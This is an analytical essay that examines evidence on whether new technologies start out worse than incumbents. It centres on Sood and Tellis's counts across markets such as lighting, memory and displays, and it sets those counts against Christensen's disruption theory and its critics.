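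Gans writes that the vast majority of new technologies perform worse on key dimensions and will continue to do so. If he is right, most new technologies start out worse and few catch up. But he gives no count, and he may be including ideas that never reached a customer, which would not be market entries.

Even a complete list of one industry's technologies can mislead if that industry is unusual. Christensen chose disk drives because technologies there followed one another so quickly. A friend had compared disk drive companies to fruit flies, which geneticists study because their generations are so short. Christensen wrote that no other industry in business history had seen such pervasive and rapid change. That makes disk drives convenient for studying how one technology follows another, but a doubtful guide to how new technologies start elsewhere. His four disruptive reductions in disk size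 also happened within two decades in a single industry, with many of the same parts and some of the same firms, so they are not independent and are weaker evidence than four cases from unrelated markets would be.

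## Two cross-market counts of entry performance

Measuring how often new technologies start out worse requires a complete list of technologies, and Sood and Tellis have compiled two. *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005) covers 14 technologies in four markets. Their later study, published as a working paper in 2010 and a journal article in 2011, covers 36 technologies in seven markets. In the smaller study, most new technologies performed better at entry than the ones they challenged. In the larger study, almost equal numbers started out better and worse.

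### Fourteen technologies in four markets

The 2005 article covers lighting, computer memory, printers and display monitors. Sood and Tellis dated each technology from its first sale and compared it with the one before it in the same market. The oldest technology in each market has no predecessor, so the 14 technologies form ten pairs.

| What the two performance paths did | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Newcomer started below and crossed once | 4 |
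| Crossed more than once | 3 |
| Never crossed | 3 |

Only four of the ten pairs followed the popular pattern of a low start and a single crossing.

Sood and Tellis report that a majority of the ten newcomers, so at least six, entered above the technologies they challenged. Four newcomers crossed once from below, so at least four entered below. The split should therefore be six above and four below. This inference holds only if Sood and Tellis judged entry and crossing against the same rival.

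Their account of monitors makes even this figure uncertain. They write that every later monitor technology entered below in resolution. The six-to-four split therefore holds only if all of those technologies are among the four that went on to overtake. If even one of them stayed behind, at least five of the ten newcomers entered below, and those that entered above are no longer a majority. The article is good evidence that many newcomers entered above in these markets, but not of whether they were slightly more or slightly fewer than half.

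Every later technology in monitors started out worse, so a researcher who had studied only that market would have concluded that new technologies always do. "Every later technology" must mean at least two, so if the six-to-four split is right, the other three markets together had at most two newcomers that started out worse.

Sood and Tellis also tested the S-curve, the usual reason for expecting a weak start, and found that a single S-curve fitted only 4 of their 13 technologies. Performance more often stayed flat for years and then jumped, so how a new technology compares with the old one at entry depends partly on how recently the old one last jumped.

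These results refute the claim that new technologies always enter below, since one counterexample is enough. They don't establish that new technologies usually enter above. If half of all new technologies entered above, a random sample of ten would still contain six or more that did so about 38 per cent of the time. With four of ten entering below, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share entering below runs from about 17 to 69 per cent. That range is consistent with most entering above, most entering below, or an even split.

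The choice of technologies might also have affected the majority. Sood and Tellis's 2004 working paper, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*, examined performance data for 23 technologies. If it was an earlier stage of the same project, as its subject and date suggest, nine technologies were dropped before the article appeared. Two or three more newcomers that entered below the older technology would have been enough to remove the six-to-four majority.

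### Thirty-six technologies in seven markets

The larger study covers the four original markets plus data transfer, music recording and painkillers. Sood and Tellis chose one performance measure for each market.

| Market | Technologies | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Computer memory | 9 | Megabytes per square inch |
| Display monitors | 6 | Pixels per square inch |
| Electrical lighting | 5 | Lumens per watt |
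| Computer printers | 5 | Dots per square inch |
| Music recording | 5 | Megabytes per square inch |
| Painkillers | 3 | Number needed to treat |
| Data transfer | 3 | Bits per second |

The number needed to treat is how many patients must take a drug for one more of them to get relief than would have otherwise, so a lower number is better. The technologies range from punched cards and scanning-disk television to holographic storage and organic LED displays.

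To score the technologies, Sood and Tellis gathered performance figures from technical journals, press releases, annual reports and museum records. They assembled 1,942 technology-years (one technology observed for one year), or roughly fifty years for each technology. Where they could find only the total improvement over several years, they assumed a steady rate. They report looking up each technology's actual standing when it entered, so this assumption should affect the later paths more than the count of starting positions.

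Scoring each technology by its best product probably makes entry below look more common than comparing typical products would. A mature technology has many products, including some with extreme performance made for a few demanding customers, while a new technology may have only one. A new technology could therefore be better than the product most people own and still be counted as entering below.

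### Seventeen below and nineteen above

Sood and Tellis report that 47 per cent of the 36 technologies entered below, which is 17, leaving 19 that entered above. Their other percentages fit this split. They report that newcomer firms introduced 47 per cent of the technologies that entered below and 58 per cent of those that entered above, which matches 8 of 17 and 11 of 19.

If these technologies were a random sample, a 95 per cent interval for the share entering below would run from about 32 to 63 per cent. The claim that new technologies usually start out worse could still be true in a weak form. If 60 per cent of all new technologies entered below, a sample of 36 would contain 17 or fewer about 8 per cent of the time. The data are equally compatible with a modest majority entering above. A strong form of the claim is much harder to defend, because if the true share were 75 per cent, fewer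 than one in a thousand samples would contain 17 or fewer.

The real uncertainty is wider than this interval because the technologies are not independent. Nine of the 36 come from computer memory, where many competed with the same rivals. Magnetic, optical and semiconductor storage each appear twice, once as computer memory and once as music recording, and Sood and Tellis measured them in megabytes per square inch both times. An oddity in one market or a questionable measure can therefore affect several entries at once.

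The earliest technology in each of the seven markets, such as incandescence in lighting, had no predecessor on the list, so Sood and Tellis must have scored these seven against something older. Their chart of painkillers, for instance, includes acupuncture, which is not one of the 36 technologies and has accurate records of efficacy only from 1971. Among the other 29 technologies, the share that entered below lies between 10 of 29 (34 per cent), if all seven entered below, and 17 of 29 (59 per cent), if all seven entered above, so it is at most a modest majority.

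The larger study does not independently confirm the smaller one. The same two researchers did both, using the same definition of a technology, and all four markets from 2005 appear again in 2010. Those markets have 25 technologies in the later study, up from 14. The additions include obsolete technologies such as vacuum tubes and acoustic delay lines, which stored data as sound pulses travelling through a material. An error in how the first study treated memory or monitors could easily have carried over into the second. Only the 11 technologies in the three added markets come from markets the first study did not cover.

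### Most newcomers cost more

Disruptive products are supposed to be cheap, so Sood and Tellis recorded whether each technology cost more or less at entry than the dominant one. The counts below are derived from their percentages.

| | Cost more | Cost less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered below | 15 (88%) | 2 (12%) | 17 |
| Entered above | 17 (89%) | 2 (11%) | 19 |

Only four of the 36 technologies were cheaper than the dominant one when they went on sale. Two of these had started out worse than the dominant technology and two had started out better, so newcomers that started out worse were no more likely to be cheap. Sood and Tellis predicted, from Christensen's theory, that technologies that started out worse would be cheaper. Instead, 15 were more expensive and two were cheaper, and their statistical test rejected an even split.

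At most two of the 36 can therefore fit Christensen's pattern of a new technology that is cheaper but worse. Most of the technologies that started out worse also cost more, as digital cameras did.

The data show that low prices were rare at entry, but not how large the price differences were, because they record only whether a technology cost more or less. A technology that cost 5 per cent more counts the same as one that cost ten times as much. It also matters whether price means the price of a product or of a unit of performance, since the two gave opposite rankings for the disk drives of 1981.

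Sood and Tellis did not consider sales, so they classed the 17 technologies that were better and more expensive as strong starters even if few people bought them at first. That may be one reason they found more strong starters than popular accounts describe.

### Six of the seventeen caught up

Sood and Tellis found that six of the 17 technologies that entered with lower performance than the dominant technology later overtook it. The other 11 had not done so by the time the records ended. The popular story, in which a newcomer starts out worse and then passes its rival, therefore describes one in six of the 36 technologies.

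Newcomers looked more successful in the earlier article, where four of ten started out worse and then overtook their predecessors. This may be because Sood and Tellis compared each technology with its predecessor in 2005, whereas their 2010 study required a newcomer to pass the best technology on sale when it entered. The larger 2010 list also includes technologies that never got beyond a niche, which would lower the success rate.

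Some of the 11 may have needed more time. To check, Sood and Tellis compared the 18 technologies that entered before 1960 with the 18 that entered later. If lack of time were the main problem, the older group should have overtaken more often. By their percentages, 8 of the older technologies and 12 of the newer ones did. But the comparison mixes technologies that entered above the existing technology with ones that entered below it, so it can't show whether the recent weak starters will eventually catch up.

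Some new technologies overtook the dominant technology in performance without displacing a leading firm. Eight of the 36 technologies displaced a leading firm, and all eight also overtook the dominant technology. Sood and Tellis call this displacement firm disruption. They don't count cases where the leader itself builds the largest share in the new technology, or where the lead passes between firms that sell the same technology.

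| Derived from published percentages | Entered below | Entered above |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 17 | 19 |
| Overtook the dominant technology | 6 | 14 |
| Displaced the leading firm | 5 | 3 |

The 14 in the right-hand column is puzzling. A technology that enters above the dominant one is already ahead, so either all 19 should count as overtaking or none should. Sood and Tellis do not explain why five don't count. The overtaking figures are therefore a poor basis for comparing the two groups, though the count of six that entered from below is clear enough.

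Five of the 17 technologies that entered below displaced the leading firm (29 per cent), compared with 3 of the 19 that entered above (16 per cent). Five of the six technologies that started out worse and caught up also displaced the leader. Christensen's theory predicts this pattern, because it holds that leaders are more likely to overlook an inferior technology. But the gap between 5 and 3 is small. If starting position made no difference, at least five of the eight displacements would still fall in the group that entered below about 28 per cent of the time.

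### The hazard model

Sood and Tellis nevertheless conclude that entering with lower performance than the existing technology reduces the chance of displacing the leading firm. They base this on a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an event will happen in a given year if it has not happened already. Hazard models suit these data because technologies entered at different times, and some had not displaced a leading firm when the records ended. The model uses years both with and without a displacement.

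Their equation for displacing the leading firm is:

ln h(t) = b₀ + f(t) + b₁E + b₂L + b₃S + b₄C + b₅O + b₆P + u

Here h(t) is the hazard in year t after entry, and f(t) lets it rise or fall as the technology ages. The other terms are features of the technology:

- E is 1 if the firm that introduced it was new to the market.
- L is 1 if the technology entered below.
- S is 1 if the firm was small, meaning that its founders formed it only to introduce the technology.
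- C is 1 if the technology was cheaper than the dominant one.
- O is its place in the order of entry.
- P is its improvement in performance over the previous year.
- u stands for lasting differences between technologies that the other terms miss.

A second equation, for overtaking the dominant technology, has the same form but leaves out L. A technology that enters above the dominant one is already ahead by definition, so L and the outcome would partly measure the same thing. Sood and Tellis estimated the two equations together and allowed their u terms to be correlated, since an unmeasured strength that helps a technology overtake might also help it displace a firm.

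The equation gives the logarithm of the hazard, so the coefficient of −2.60 on L means that entering below multiplies the yearly chance of displacing the leading firm by e^(−2.60), or about 0.07. Suppose a technology that entered above had a 2 per cent chance each year. Its chance over 30 years would be 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 per cent. An otherwise identical technology that entered below would have a yearly chance of about 0.15 per cent and a 30-year chance of about 4 per cent. The published t-value of −3.5 gives a wide 95 per cent interval for the multiplier, from about 0.02 to 0.32, but even at the top of that range entering below would reduce the yearly chance by about two-thirds.

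The raw counts show the opposite pattern, with 29 per cent of the technologies that entered below displacing a leader, compared with 16 per cent of those that entered above. Both results can be right, because the counts compare all technologies in the two groups, whereas the coefficient compares technologies that are alike in age, price, order of entry, type of firm and rate of improvement. If the two groups differ in those respects, adjusting for them can reverse the result.

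The type of firm does not seem to explain the reversal. Entrants did worse than established firms in the model and introduced a smaller share of the technologies that entered below the existing technology, which could have made low starts look better in the raw counts. But Sood and Tellis give enough percentages to separate the effect of firm type from that of starting performance.

| Who introduced it | Entered below: displaced the leader | Entered above: displaced the leader |
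|---|---|---|
| Entrant | 2 of 8 | 1 of 11 |
| Established firm | 3 of 9 | 2 of 8 |

In these derived counts, technologies that entered below did slightly better in both rows, so the reversal must come from something else in the model. Price is an unlikely cause, since only four technologies were cheap.

The rate of improvement is a more plausible explanation. Faster improvement raised the chance of displacing the leader, and technologies that start from a low level often make large percentage gains. In the model, their success would then appear as an effect of fast improvement, and their low start as a handicap. But the low start may be the reason the percentage gains are large, so a manager can't easily separate the two. The raw count is the more direct guide to how often weak newcomers displace the leader, while the coefficient is more useful for comparing two technologies that are improving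 at the same rate.

The model is also estimated from only eight cases of displacement in 1,942 technology-years, which is too few for a model with six features, a changing baseline and a term for hidden differences. A common rule of thumb is about ten events for each coefficient. When Sood and Tellis added interactions between the features, the model did not produce a solution, which they attribute to the small number of events.

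Other estimates in the model look unstable as well. In Sood and Tellis's data, 57 per cent of the technologies introduced by entrants overtook the dominant technology, against 63 per cent of those from established firms. Yet the model implies that an entrant's technology had about one thirty-seventh of the yearly chance of overtaking that an established firm's had. The baseline hazard of firm displacement fell by about 6 per cent a year between year 8 and year 28 when Sood and Tellis estimated the equation alone, but by 85 per cent a year when they estimated it jointly with the other equation. Such a large change suggests that the data cannot determine the baseline reliably, and the coefficient on L is estimated from the same eight events.

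The model's estimates of the effect of price have a similar weakness, because they rest on four cheap technologies. A technology that was cheaper at entry had about a 42 per cent higher yearly chance of displacing the leader and a 13 per cent higher chance of overtaking the dominant technology. Sood and Tellis regard this as the one part of Christensen's theory that their data support. In a 2014 summary for managers, they write that price mattered less than quality, and that superior technologies also succeeded at higher prices.

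### How well the model predicted

Sood and Tellis tested the model by leaving out one technology at a time, estimating the equations from the other 35 and predicting what would happen to the one left out. This is a fairer test than measuring how well a model fits the data used to build it. They used the simpler version of the model, in which the two equations are separate.

Using only information from the time of entry, the model correctly predicted the outcome for 75 per cent of the technologies that overtook the dominant one and 63 per cent of those that did not. These percentages correspond to 15 of 20 and 10 of 16, or 25 correct predictions out of 36. The model therefore did somewhat better than predicting that every technology would overtake the dominant one, which would have been correct 20 times.

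It was less useful for firms. It correctly predicted 5 of the 8 technologies that displaced the leader (63 per cent) and 20 of the 28 that did not (71 per cent), but it wrongly predicted displacement in the other eight cases. It was therefore right 25 times out of 36, while someone who predicted that no technology would ever displace the leader would have been right 28 times. That person would have missed all eight displacements, however, and a firm that fears being displaced may accept eight false alarms to get five correct warnings.

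Sood and Tellis updated the model each year with new information, which should have improved its predictions. It became better at identifying technologies that would not overtake, but worse at identifying those that would. For firms, the share of displacements it correctly predicted fell from 63 to 49 per cent. Their conclusion that the model predicts well is generous, especially for displacement, the event managers would most like to foresee.

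### The published version and other evidence

The percentages above come from the 2010 working paper. The abstract of Sood and Tellis's 2011 article in *Marketing Science* gives the same totals of 36 technologies and seven markets, and the same main findings. Technologies that enter below come from established firms as often as from entrants, are not cheaper than older technologies and rarely displace firms, and entering below significantly reduces the hazard of disruption. The abstract does not give the share that entered below, so it does not confirm the 47 per cent.

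The working paper has some slips, so it is worth checking against the final article. Its discussion says that established firms introduced more technologies than entrants did, but its percentages imply 17 from established firms and 19 from entrants. Its appendix also appears to swap two types of painkiller, because it describes opioids as acting on the enzymes that anti-inflammatory drugs block. Neither slip affects the 17 to 19 split in entry performance, but in a sample this small, reclassifying two technologies would turn a narrow majority above into a narrow majority below.

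Researchers have built other complete lists of technologies for single industries. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click* describes a study of ten technologies introduced over 40 years in semiconductor lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns on chips. The researchers interviewed about 30 industry experts and gathered data on technologies, markets and firms to find out why some technologies spread faster than others. Their list could supply a third count if someone compared each technology's performance at its first sale with that of its best rival, but the count would cover only one fast-moving industry, as the disk drive records do.

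More recent theory has also moved away from the single pattern of a weak start followed by a permanent victory. *Disruptive Timing*, a *Management Science* paper, sorts disruptions into five types: perfect, postponed, passing, phased and partial. It describes the "perfect" cases as the ones researchers have often studied, and adds others in which disruption is temporary or mixed. The typology allows for courses like those in the 2005 article, where six of the ten pairs either crossed repeatedly or never crossed. The paper does not count how many technologies enter above or below the ones they challenge.

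## Objections to the counts and how measurement changes them

The count is 17 technologies that entered below their older rivals and 19 that entered above, so reclassifying two of the 19 would reverse the majority. Each classification depends on which older technology a researcher picks as the rival, which measure of performance they use, whether they allow for price, and which date they treat as the start.

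Critics of disruption theory raised some of these problems before Sood and Tellis published either article. In *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), Danneels asked whether disruptive technologies always start with lower performance. One of his counterexamples was the DVD, which had a better picture than the videocassette from the start. Even this case depends on the measure, because early DVD players could only play discs, and a household that recorded television programmes would have ranked the cassette higher.

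### Choosing the rival

Sood and Tellis left out the early years when a market had only one technology, because disruption needs at least two. But they must have given the first technology in each market a starting position, because no way of dividing up the other 29 technologies gives all the percentages they published for price and type of firm.

The first technology in lighting was incandescence, which the paper lists as entering below. The other six first technologies are punched cards, scanning-disk television, impact printers, mechanical sound recording, opioids, and copper or aluminium wires. An appendix explains how each of the 36 technologies works but not whether it entered above or below, so the classifications of these six are unknown. It is also hard to say what some of them competed with. For example, nobody had sold recorded sound before mechanical recording, so there was no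 earlier recording density to beat.

Excluding the seven first technologies leaves 29, of which between 10 (34 per cent) and 16 (55 per cent) entered below. The upper limit is 16 because incandescence, one of the seven, was among the 17 low starts. The exclusion could therefore turn a near-even split into a clear majority entering above or a slight majority entering below. It can't strongly support the popular claim, because even 16 of 29 has a 95 per cent interval of about 38 to 72 per cent.

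The count can also depend on the order in which technologies entered. Sood and Tellis date the first arc-discharge and gas-discharge lamps to the same year, 1908, and say that both entered above the best lamp then available. Both could have beaten the incandescent bulb, but if the better of the two went on sale even a few months earlier, the other entered below it. Yearly dates can't show which came first, and reclassifying one lamp as entering below would make the count 18 to 18.

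Comparing each newcomer with the best-selling technology instead of the best-performing one could only lower the number that start out worse or leave it unchanged. The best seller is never better than the best performer, so a newcomer that beats the best performer also beats the best seller. Some newcomers that trail the best performer may beat the best seller too.

### Choosing the measure

Whether a new technology started out worse can depend on the measure, and display monitors are the clearest example. Three new display technologies had lower resolution than the older screens, but each offered something those screens lacked.

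| Newcomer | Resolution at entry | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid-crystal display (LCD) | Below | Compactness |
| Plasma | Below | Screen size |
| Organic LED (OLED) | Below | Convenience and low power use |

A maker of portable computers would have cared most about compactness, and by that standard the LCD started out better than the cathode-ray tube. If each of the three screens were scored on the attribute it added, the number that started out worse would fall from 17 of 36 to 14, or 39 per cent.

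Pixels per square inch is also an awkward measure for plasma screens, because a larger screen scores lower for the same number of pixels, and size was the main attraction of plasma. If a 15-inch monitor and a 42-inch plasma screen of the same shape both showed 1,024 by 768 pixels, the monitor would have about 7,300 pixels per square inch and the plasma screen about 930. The plasma screen would score roughly an eighth as well, although it would show the same picture and viewers would normally sit further from it.

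Computer memory matters more to the total because it supplies nine of the 36 technologies. Sood and Tellis score it by density and treat transfer speed and accessibility as secondary dimensions. A standard punched card had 960 punching positions on about 24 square inches, or 40 per square inch. A vacuum-tube memory needed roughly one tube and one square inch per bit, so it almost certainly started out far worse than the card on density. But a tube could switch in about a millionth of a second, while early card machines needed a tenth of a second or more to read a card, so an engineer who needed working memory for a fast computer would have ranked the tube first.

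If researchers could choose the measure separately for each technology, they could get almost any answer. Nearly every newcomer beats its rivals on something, so judging each one on its best attribute would leave few or none starting out worse. Judged on price, all but four would start out worse, because they cost more than the technologies they challenged. Using the measure that mainstream buyers care about most removes this choice, and it is the right rule for testing whether newcomers start out worse in the ordinary sense.

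The rule still requires someone to find out what mainstream buyers wanted. Danneels points out that car buyers weigh many qualities, including speed, range, styling, crash safety and running costs, so a single measure may not capture their choice. Sood and Tellis used one measure for each market's whole history, which in lighting is 127 years. Lumens per watt may be a good guide to what a factory owner wanted in 1950, but the first buyers of electric lamps in the 1880s may have cared more about clean air and the risk of fire.

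Danneels also has a theoretical objection to fixing the measure in advance. He defines a disruptive technology as one that changes the performance measures on which firms compete. If he is right, a fixed measure will miss the change that matters. Sood and Tellis (2010) answered that competition for mainstream buyers stayed on the primary dimension in every market, and that performance on it kept improving. The continued improvement is weak evidence that competition stayed there, because makers can keep improving resolution after buyers have started choosing screens for other reasons. Sood and Tellis (2014) themselves wrote that the new dimensions gained importance over time.

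The dispute affects the later history of a technology more than its start. If buyers in the 1970s chose screens mainly by resolution, the LCD started out worse than existing screens, even if buyers thirty years later chose screens for their thinness. Danneels's definition would change only how researchers interpret the LCD's eventual success.

### Allowing for price

A technology can perform better than its rival and still be worse value. Sood and Tellis could not find performance per dollar for every technology in every year, but they repeated their analysis for printers using resolution per dollar. On that measure, four of the five printer technologies started out worse than the dominant technology, and all five cost more.

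The text and the table in their paper are inconsistent about which technology was the exception. In the table, the pen plotter, which draws with motor-driven pens, entered above. In the text, it is one of the four that entered below, and the exception came from a firm new to the market. That would make thermal printing the exception, since it was the only other printer technology from such a firm.

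| Printer technology | Introduced by | In the table | In the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot matrix | Established firm | Below | Below |
| Pen plotter | New firm | Above | Below |
| Laser | Established firm | Below | Below |
| Inkjet | Established firm | Below | Below |
| Thermal | New firm | Below | Above (by elimination) |

The chart of resolution per dollar leaves out the pen plotter, so it can't settle the matter. The total is four of five either way, but the omission is a reason to be cautious about any single verdict.

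Dot matrix, the earliest of the five, is also listed in the table as entering below and as coming from a firm already in the market, so Sood and Tellis must have had some older way of printing in mind. If dot matrix also entered below on resolution alone, the upper end of the recount without first technologies would fall from 16 to 15 of 29, or 52 per cent.

Sood and Tellis say that the printer results are very similar to those for other markets. The starting positions are only loosely similar, since four of the five printer technologies (80 per cent) entered below the existing technology, compared with 47 per cent of all technologies on plain performance. But five cases are too few to show a real difference. If the true share were 47 per cent, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance that four or more out of five would enter below.

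The published counts imply that between 15 and 34 of the 36 technologies, or 42 to 94 per cent, started out with lower performance per dollar than the technologies they challenged. Fifteen performed worse and cost more, so their performance per dollar must have been lower. Two performed better and cost less, so theirs must have been higher. The other 19 could fall on either side because they performed better but cost more, or performed worse but cost less.

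Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 17 technologies that were better but more expensive. Each would move from above the old technology to below it if its price was higher by a larger factor than its performance. For example, a lamp that gives twice as much light per watt but costs three times as much has two-thirds of the efficacy per dollar. High prices are common among new products, so adjusting for price would probably move the full count considerably towards the popular claim. No other choice a researcher could make would favour that claim as much.

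Whether a new technology counts as worse can depend on the unit used to measure performance. Suppose a new printer prints 300 dots per inch along a line, the old one prints 150, and the new one costs three times as much. Measured along a line, the new printer has twice the resolution but only two-thirds of the resolution per dollar. Sood and Tellis measure dots per square inch, which makes the new printer four times as good and a third better per dollar. The choice between inches and square inches can change which printer ranks higher only when price is included.

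Price also has several meanings. Danneels notes that digital cameras cost more than film cameras to buy but less to use. A professional who took thousands of pictures a year might have found the digital camera cheaper, while someone who shot one roll of film on holiday would not. For printers, the purchase price leaves out ink and toner, which can cost more than the machine over its life.

Of the four printer technologies that started out worse than the existing technology, only inkjet, which IBM introduced, caught up on resolution per dollar, overtaking dot matrix in 1987. A per-dollar test therefore makes weak starts look more common, but it doesn't make later overtaking look more common.

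### Choosing the date, and counting the failures

Counting from first sale ignores any shortfall a technology had in the laboratory. In Sood and Tellis's 2005 article, the gap between first demonstration and first sale averaged 15.1 years, long enough for a new technology to catch up a great deal. If the new technology improved by 20 per cent a year and the old one by 10 per cent, the new one would gain on the old by a factor of about 3.7 in that time. A prototype with 27 per cent of its rival's performance would then be level with it at first sale.

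Many technologies that outperformed the established ones when they entered the market may have been far behind when engineers first demonstrated them. Researchers who counted from the first demonstration might therefore find that a large majority started out worse.

Waiting doesn't always help a new technology, since the old one may improve faster in the meantime. Research on the new technology can even contribute to that improvement. Christensen and colleagues cite Adner and Kapoor's work on chip lithography, where toolmakers developed a better lens for a new kind of equipment and then fitted it to the old kind as well.

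Hybrid products make the date of entry harder to define. Early steamships were slower, less reliable and more expensive to run than sailing ships, so ocean shippers had no use for them. Steam caught on first on rivers and lakes, where moving without wind was especially useful. But shipbuilders also put steam engines in some ocean-going sailing ships to help them manoeuvre near ports. A researcher who compares a pure steamship with a sailing ship will conclude that steam entered below sail. One who treats the hybrid as the first ocean-going steam product could conclude that steam entered level or above, because the ship kept its sails. This problem rarely arises with lighting and painkillers, but it would matter in a count that included transport.

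Counting from either date leaves out technologies that developers abandoned before selling anything. Danneels observes that all of Christensen's case studies concern technologies that succeeded, and he mentions Iridium, a satellite telephone system that failed commercially, as the kind of case they omit. Sood and Tellis's rule would include a failure like Iridium because it reached customers, but would exclude a storage device that never left the laboratory.

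Adding abandoned projects would raise the share of weak starts if most of them were worse than the existing technology when developers gave up. Adding three worse projects would make the count 20 of 39, a bare majority, and adding 21 would raise the share to two-thirds. Twenty-one is not implausible for seven markets over more than a century, because one market can have many candidates at once. A 2000 magazine article that Danneels cites reviewed many storage technologies that might replace the hard disk.

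Danneels proposed that researchers take a scientific field, such as nuclear physics or genetics, list every technology that emerged from it, and follow each one's performance, uses and effects. He thought the study would have to be historical because the technologies might take decades to develop. Such a list would solve the problem of missing failures, but it would make starting positions harder to score. A technology with no known use has no mainstream buyers and no rival to compare it with. Any count of starting positions therefore has to begin when a technology has at least an intended use, which is much harder to date than a first sale.

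### Technologies, products and business models

The longest-running dispute is about what researchers should count. Sood and Tellis count scientific principles. Christensen began with products such as disk drives and later moved to business models, the ways firms make money. In their 2003 book, he and Michael Raynor replaced "disruptive technology" with "disruptive innovation", partly to accommodate this change.

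Christensen explained the change in a 2006 article, writing that disruption "was not a technology problem; it was a business model problem" (as quoted by Christensen and colleagues). Andy Grove, a former head of Intel, gave the example of the minicomputer maker DEC. Its engineers knew how to design personal computers, but the company could not make them a priority because they sold at lower prices and margins than minicomputers. On this view, a new technology threatens a firm when selling it would undermine the firm's business model, whatever scientific principle the technology uses.

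Critics saw the widening of Christensen's concepts as a weakness. Danneels wrote that they became "increasingly stretched" as Christensen applied them to shops, online banking and digital imaging. He also complained that Christensen gave no clear criteria for deciding whether a technology was disruptive, and did not say which typical features of disruptive technologies, such as low price, were essential. Sood and Tellis cite articles that found the term ambiguous, the evidence too thin to generalise from and the theory unable to predict, including Tellis's own 2006 article, *Disruptive Technology or Visionary Leadership?*

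Christensen's side can partly answer the objection about prediction. Raynor classified 48 ventures that Intel had launched, using their business plans and without knowing how they had turned out. Christensen and colleagues report that the theory's predictions of which ventures survived were statistically significant. But only about 10 per cent survived, or roughly five, and survival is a cruder outcome than taking over a market. In a separate test, Christensen and others made forecasts for six industries and were right about four.

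The business-model reply seriously weakens one of Sood and Tellis's conclusions. They call every technology that starts out performing worse than the one it challenges "potentially disruptive" and report that such technologies rarely displace leading firms. Because 15 of these 17 technologies were also more expensive, Christensen could fairly answer that most were not the kind of cheap, simple product his theory describes. Discount shops and low-cost steel mills are central to the theory, but neither could appear on a list of platforms in lighting or computer memory. Sood and Tellis accept that their results apply only to platforms and that innovations in products and business models may also disrupt markets.

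The reply affects the count of starting positions much less. Whether the LCD threatened a particular company depended on how that company made its money, but the LCD had fewer pixels per square inch than the cathode-ray tube whichever company sold it. Studying business models instead would mean asking a different question about different cases, and there is no obvious measure of a discount shop's performance comparable to lumens per watt for lighting.

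In their 2018 review, Christensen and colleagues do not dispute the 47 per cent. They describe the 2005 article as an attempt to question the performance paths in the traditional model, and the 2011 article as evidence against "high-end disruption". The second description fits the finding that cheaper newcomers were somewhat more likely to displace a leading firm, but it fits the raw counts poorly, because at least four of the eight technologies that displaced a leading firm were more expensive than their rivals, and three performed better from the start.

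In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory by surveying and interviewing experts about 77 cases he had discussed, which included products and business models as well as technologies. According to Christensen and colleagues, King and Baatartogtokh concluded that many of the theory's exemplary cases did not fit its conditions and predictions. Because Christensen had picked these cases as illustrations, a list drawn up by a neutral rule would probably fit the theory less well. Counting business models instead of scientific principles therefore still does not support the claim that newcomers usually start out worse and then win.

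## Repeated crossings between old and new technologies

The lead between an old and a new technology can change long after the new one goes on sale, and in a few markets it has changed more than once. The best-described case is electric lighting, which Sood and Tellis follow from 1879 to 2000.

### Electric lamps since 1879

Five kinds of lamp went on sale in that period. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) gives different dates of first sale for three of them.

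| Lamp | First seller | Date in the 2010 paper | Date in the 2012 article | Entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent | Edison Lamp Works | 1879 | 1879 | Below |
| Arc discharge | Cooper Hewitt Lamp Co. | 1908 | 1908 | Above |
| Gas discharge | Philips | 1908 | 1932 | Above |
| Microwave | Philips | 1932 | 1989 | Below |
| LED | RCA | 1971 | 1965 | Below |

The 2012 dates are more believable for the two Philips lamps. Philips introduced its low-pressure sodium lamp, a gas-discharge lamp, in 1932, and microwave lamps went on sale only around 1990. If gas discharge did enter in 1932, it had to beat arc-discharge lamps that had been on sale for 24 years. Arc discharge would then clearly have entered first, and the order of entry would give no reason to move either lamp into the group that entered below.

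An older rival, the open carbon arc lamp, may also explain why the incandescent bulb is counted as starting out worse. These lamps, which burn in air and are not among the five technologies, lit streets in Paris in the late 1870s. They probably gave more light per watt than Edison's first bulbs, but they were far too bright for a living room.

The repeated crossing in lighting was between the two discharge lamps. Gas discharge lost the lead to arc discharge and regained it almost twenty years later. The two lamps differ mainly in the pressure of the gas that carries the current, which is higher in an arc-discharge lamp. A researcher who treated both lamps as using one scientific principle would count them as one platform and find no repeated crossing in lighting.

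William Nordhaus's 1996 history of the price of light independently supports the view that the efficiency of incandescent bulbs stayed flat for decades and that gas-discharge lamps were far more efficient. It lists Edison's bulb at about 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883, the tungsten bulb at about 12 from 1920 to 1980, and an early compact fluorescent lamp, a form of gas discharge, at about 68 in 1992. It can't confirm that the two discharge lamps changed places in efficiency, because Nordhaus tracked the lighting that households used, and the most efficient discharge lamps mostly lit streets and factories.

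LEDs had not overtaken discharge lamps when Sood and Tellis's record ended in 2000. Their chart of lamp efficacy stops at 200 lumens per watt. The European Union's top energy class for lamps, in force since 2021, requires at least 210, and LED bulbs that meet it are on sale. Counting this crossing would raise the number of technologies that started out worse than the ones they challenged and later overtook them from six to seven of the 17.

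### How common repeated crossings are

Sood and Tellis found four cases of repeated crossing among their 36 technologies, two in computer memory and two in lighting. If each case is one technology, that is 11 per cent of the total, or a fifth of the 20 technologies that ever overtook the dominant one. The two lighting cases seem to be one rivalry counted from both sides, since the only crossings Sood and Tellis report in that market are between arc discharge and gas discharge.

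The count also seems to omit at least one rivalry that met the definition. Sood and colleagues write that liquid-crystal displays first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, that the tubes regained the lead for a few years, and that liquid crystal won decisively in 2001. Monitors are one of the seven markets in the 2010 paper, but none of its four cases involves them. The two studies may have used different performance figures, which could explain the omission.

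Repeated crossings were more common in the 2005 article, where three of ten pairs crossed more than once. That article compared each technology with its predecessor, so every pair had a chance to cross back and forth. In the larger study, many of the 36 technologies never took the lead, and those that entered late had little time to lose it and regain it. The true frequency is therefore probably higher than 11 per cent, but the data are too limited to estimate by how much.

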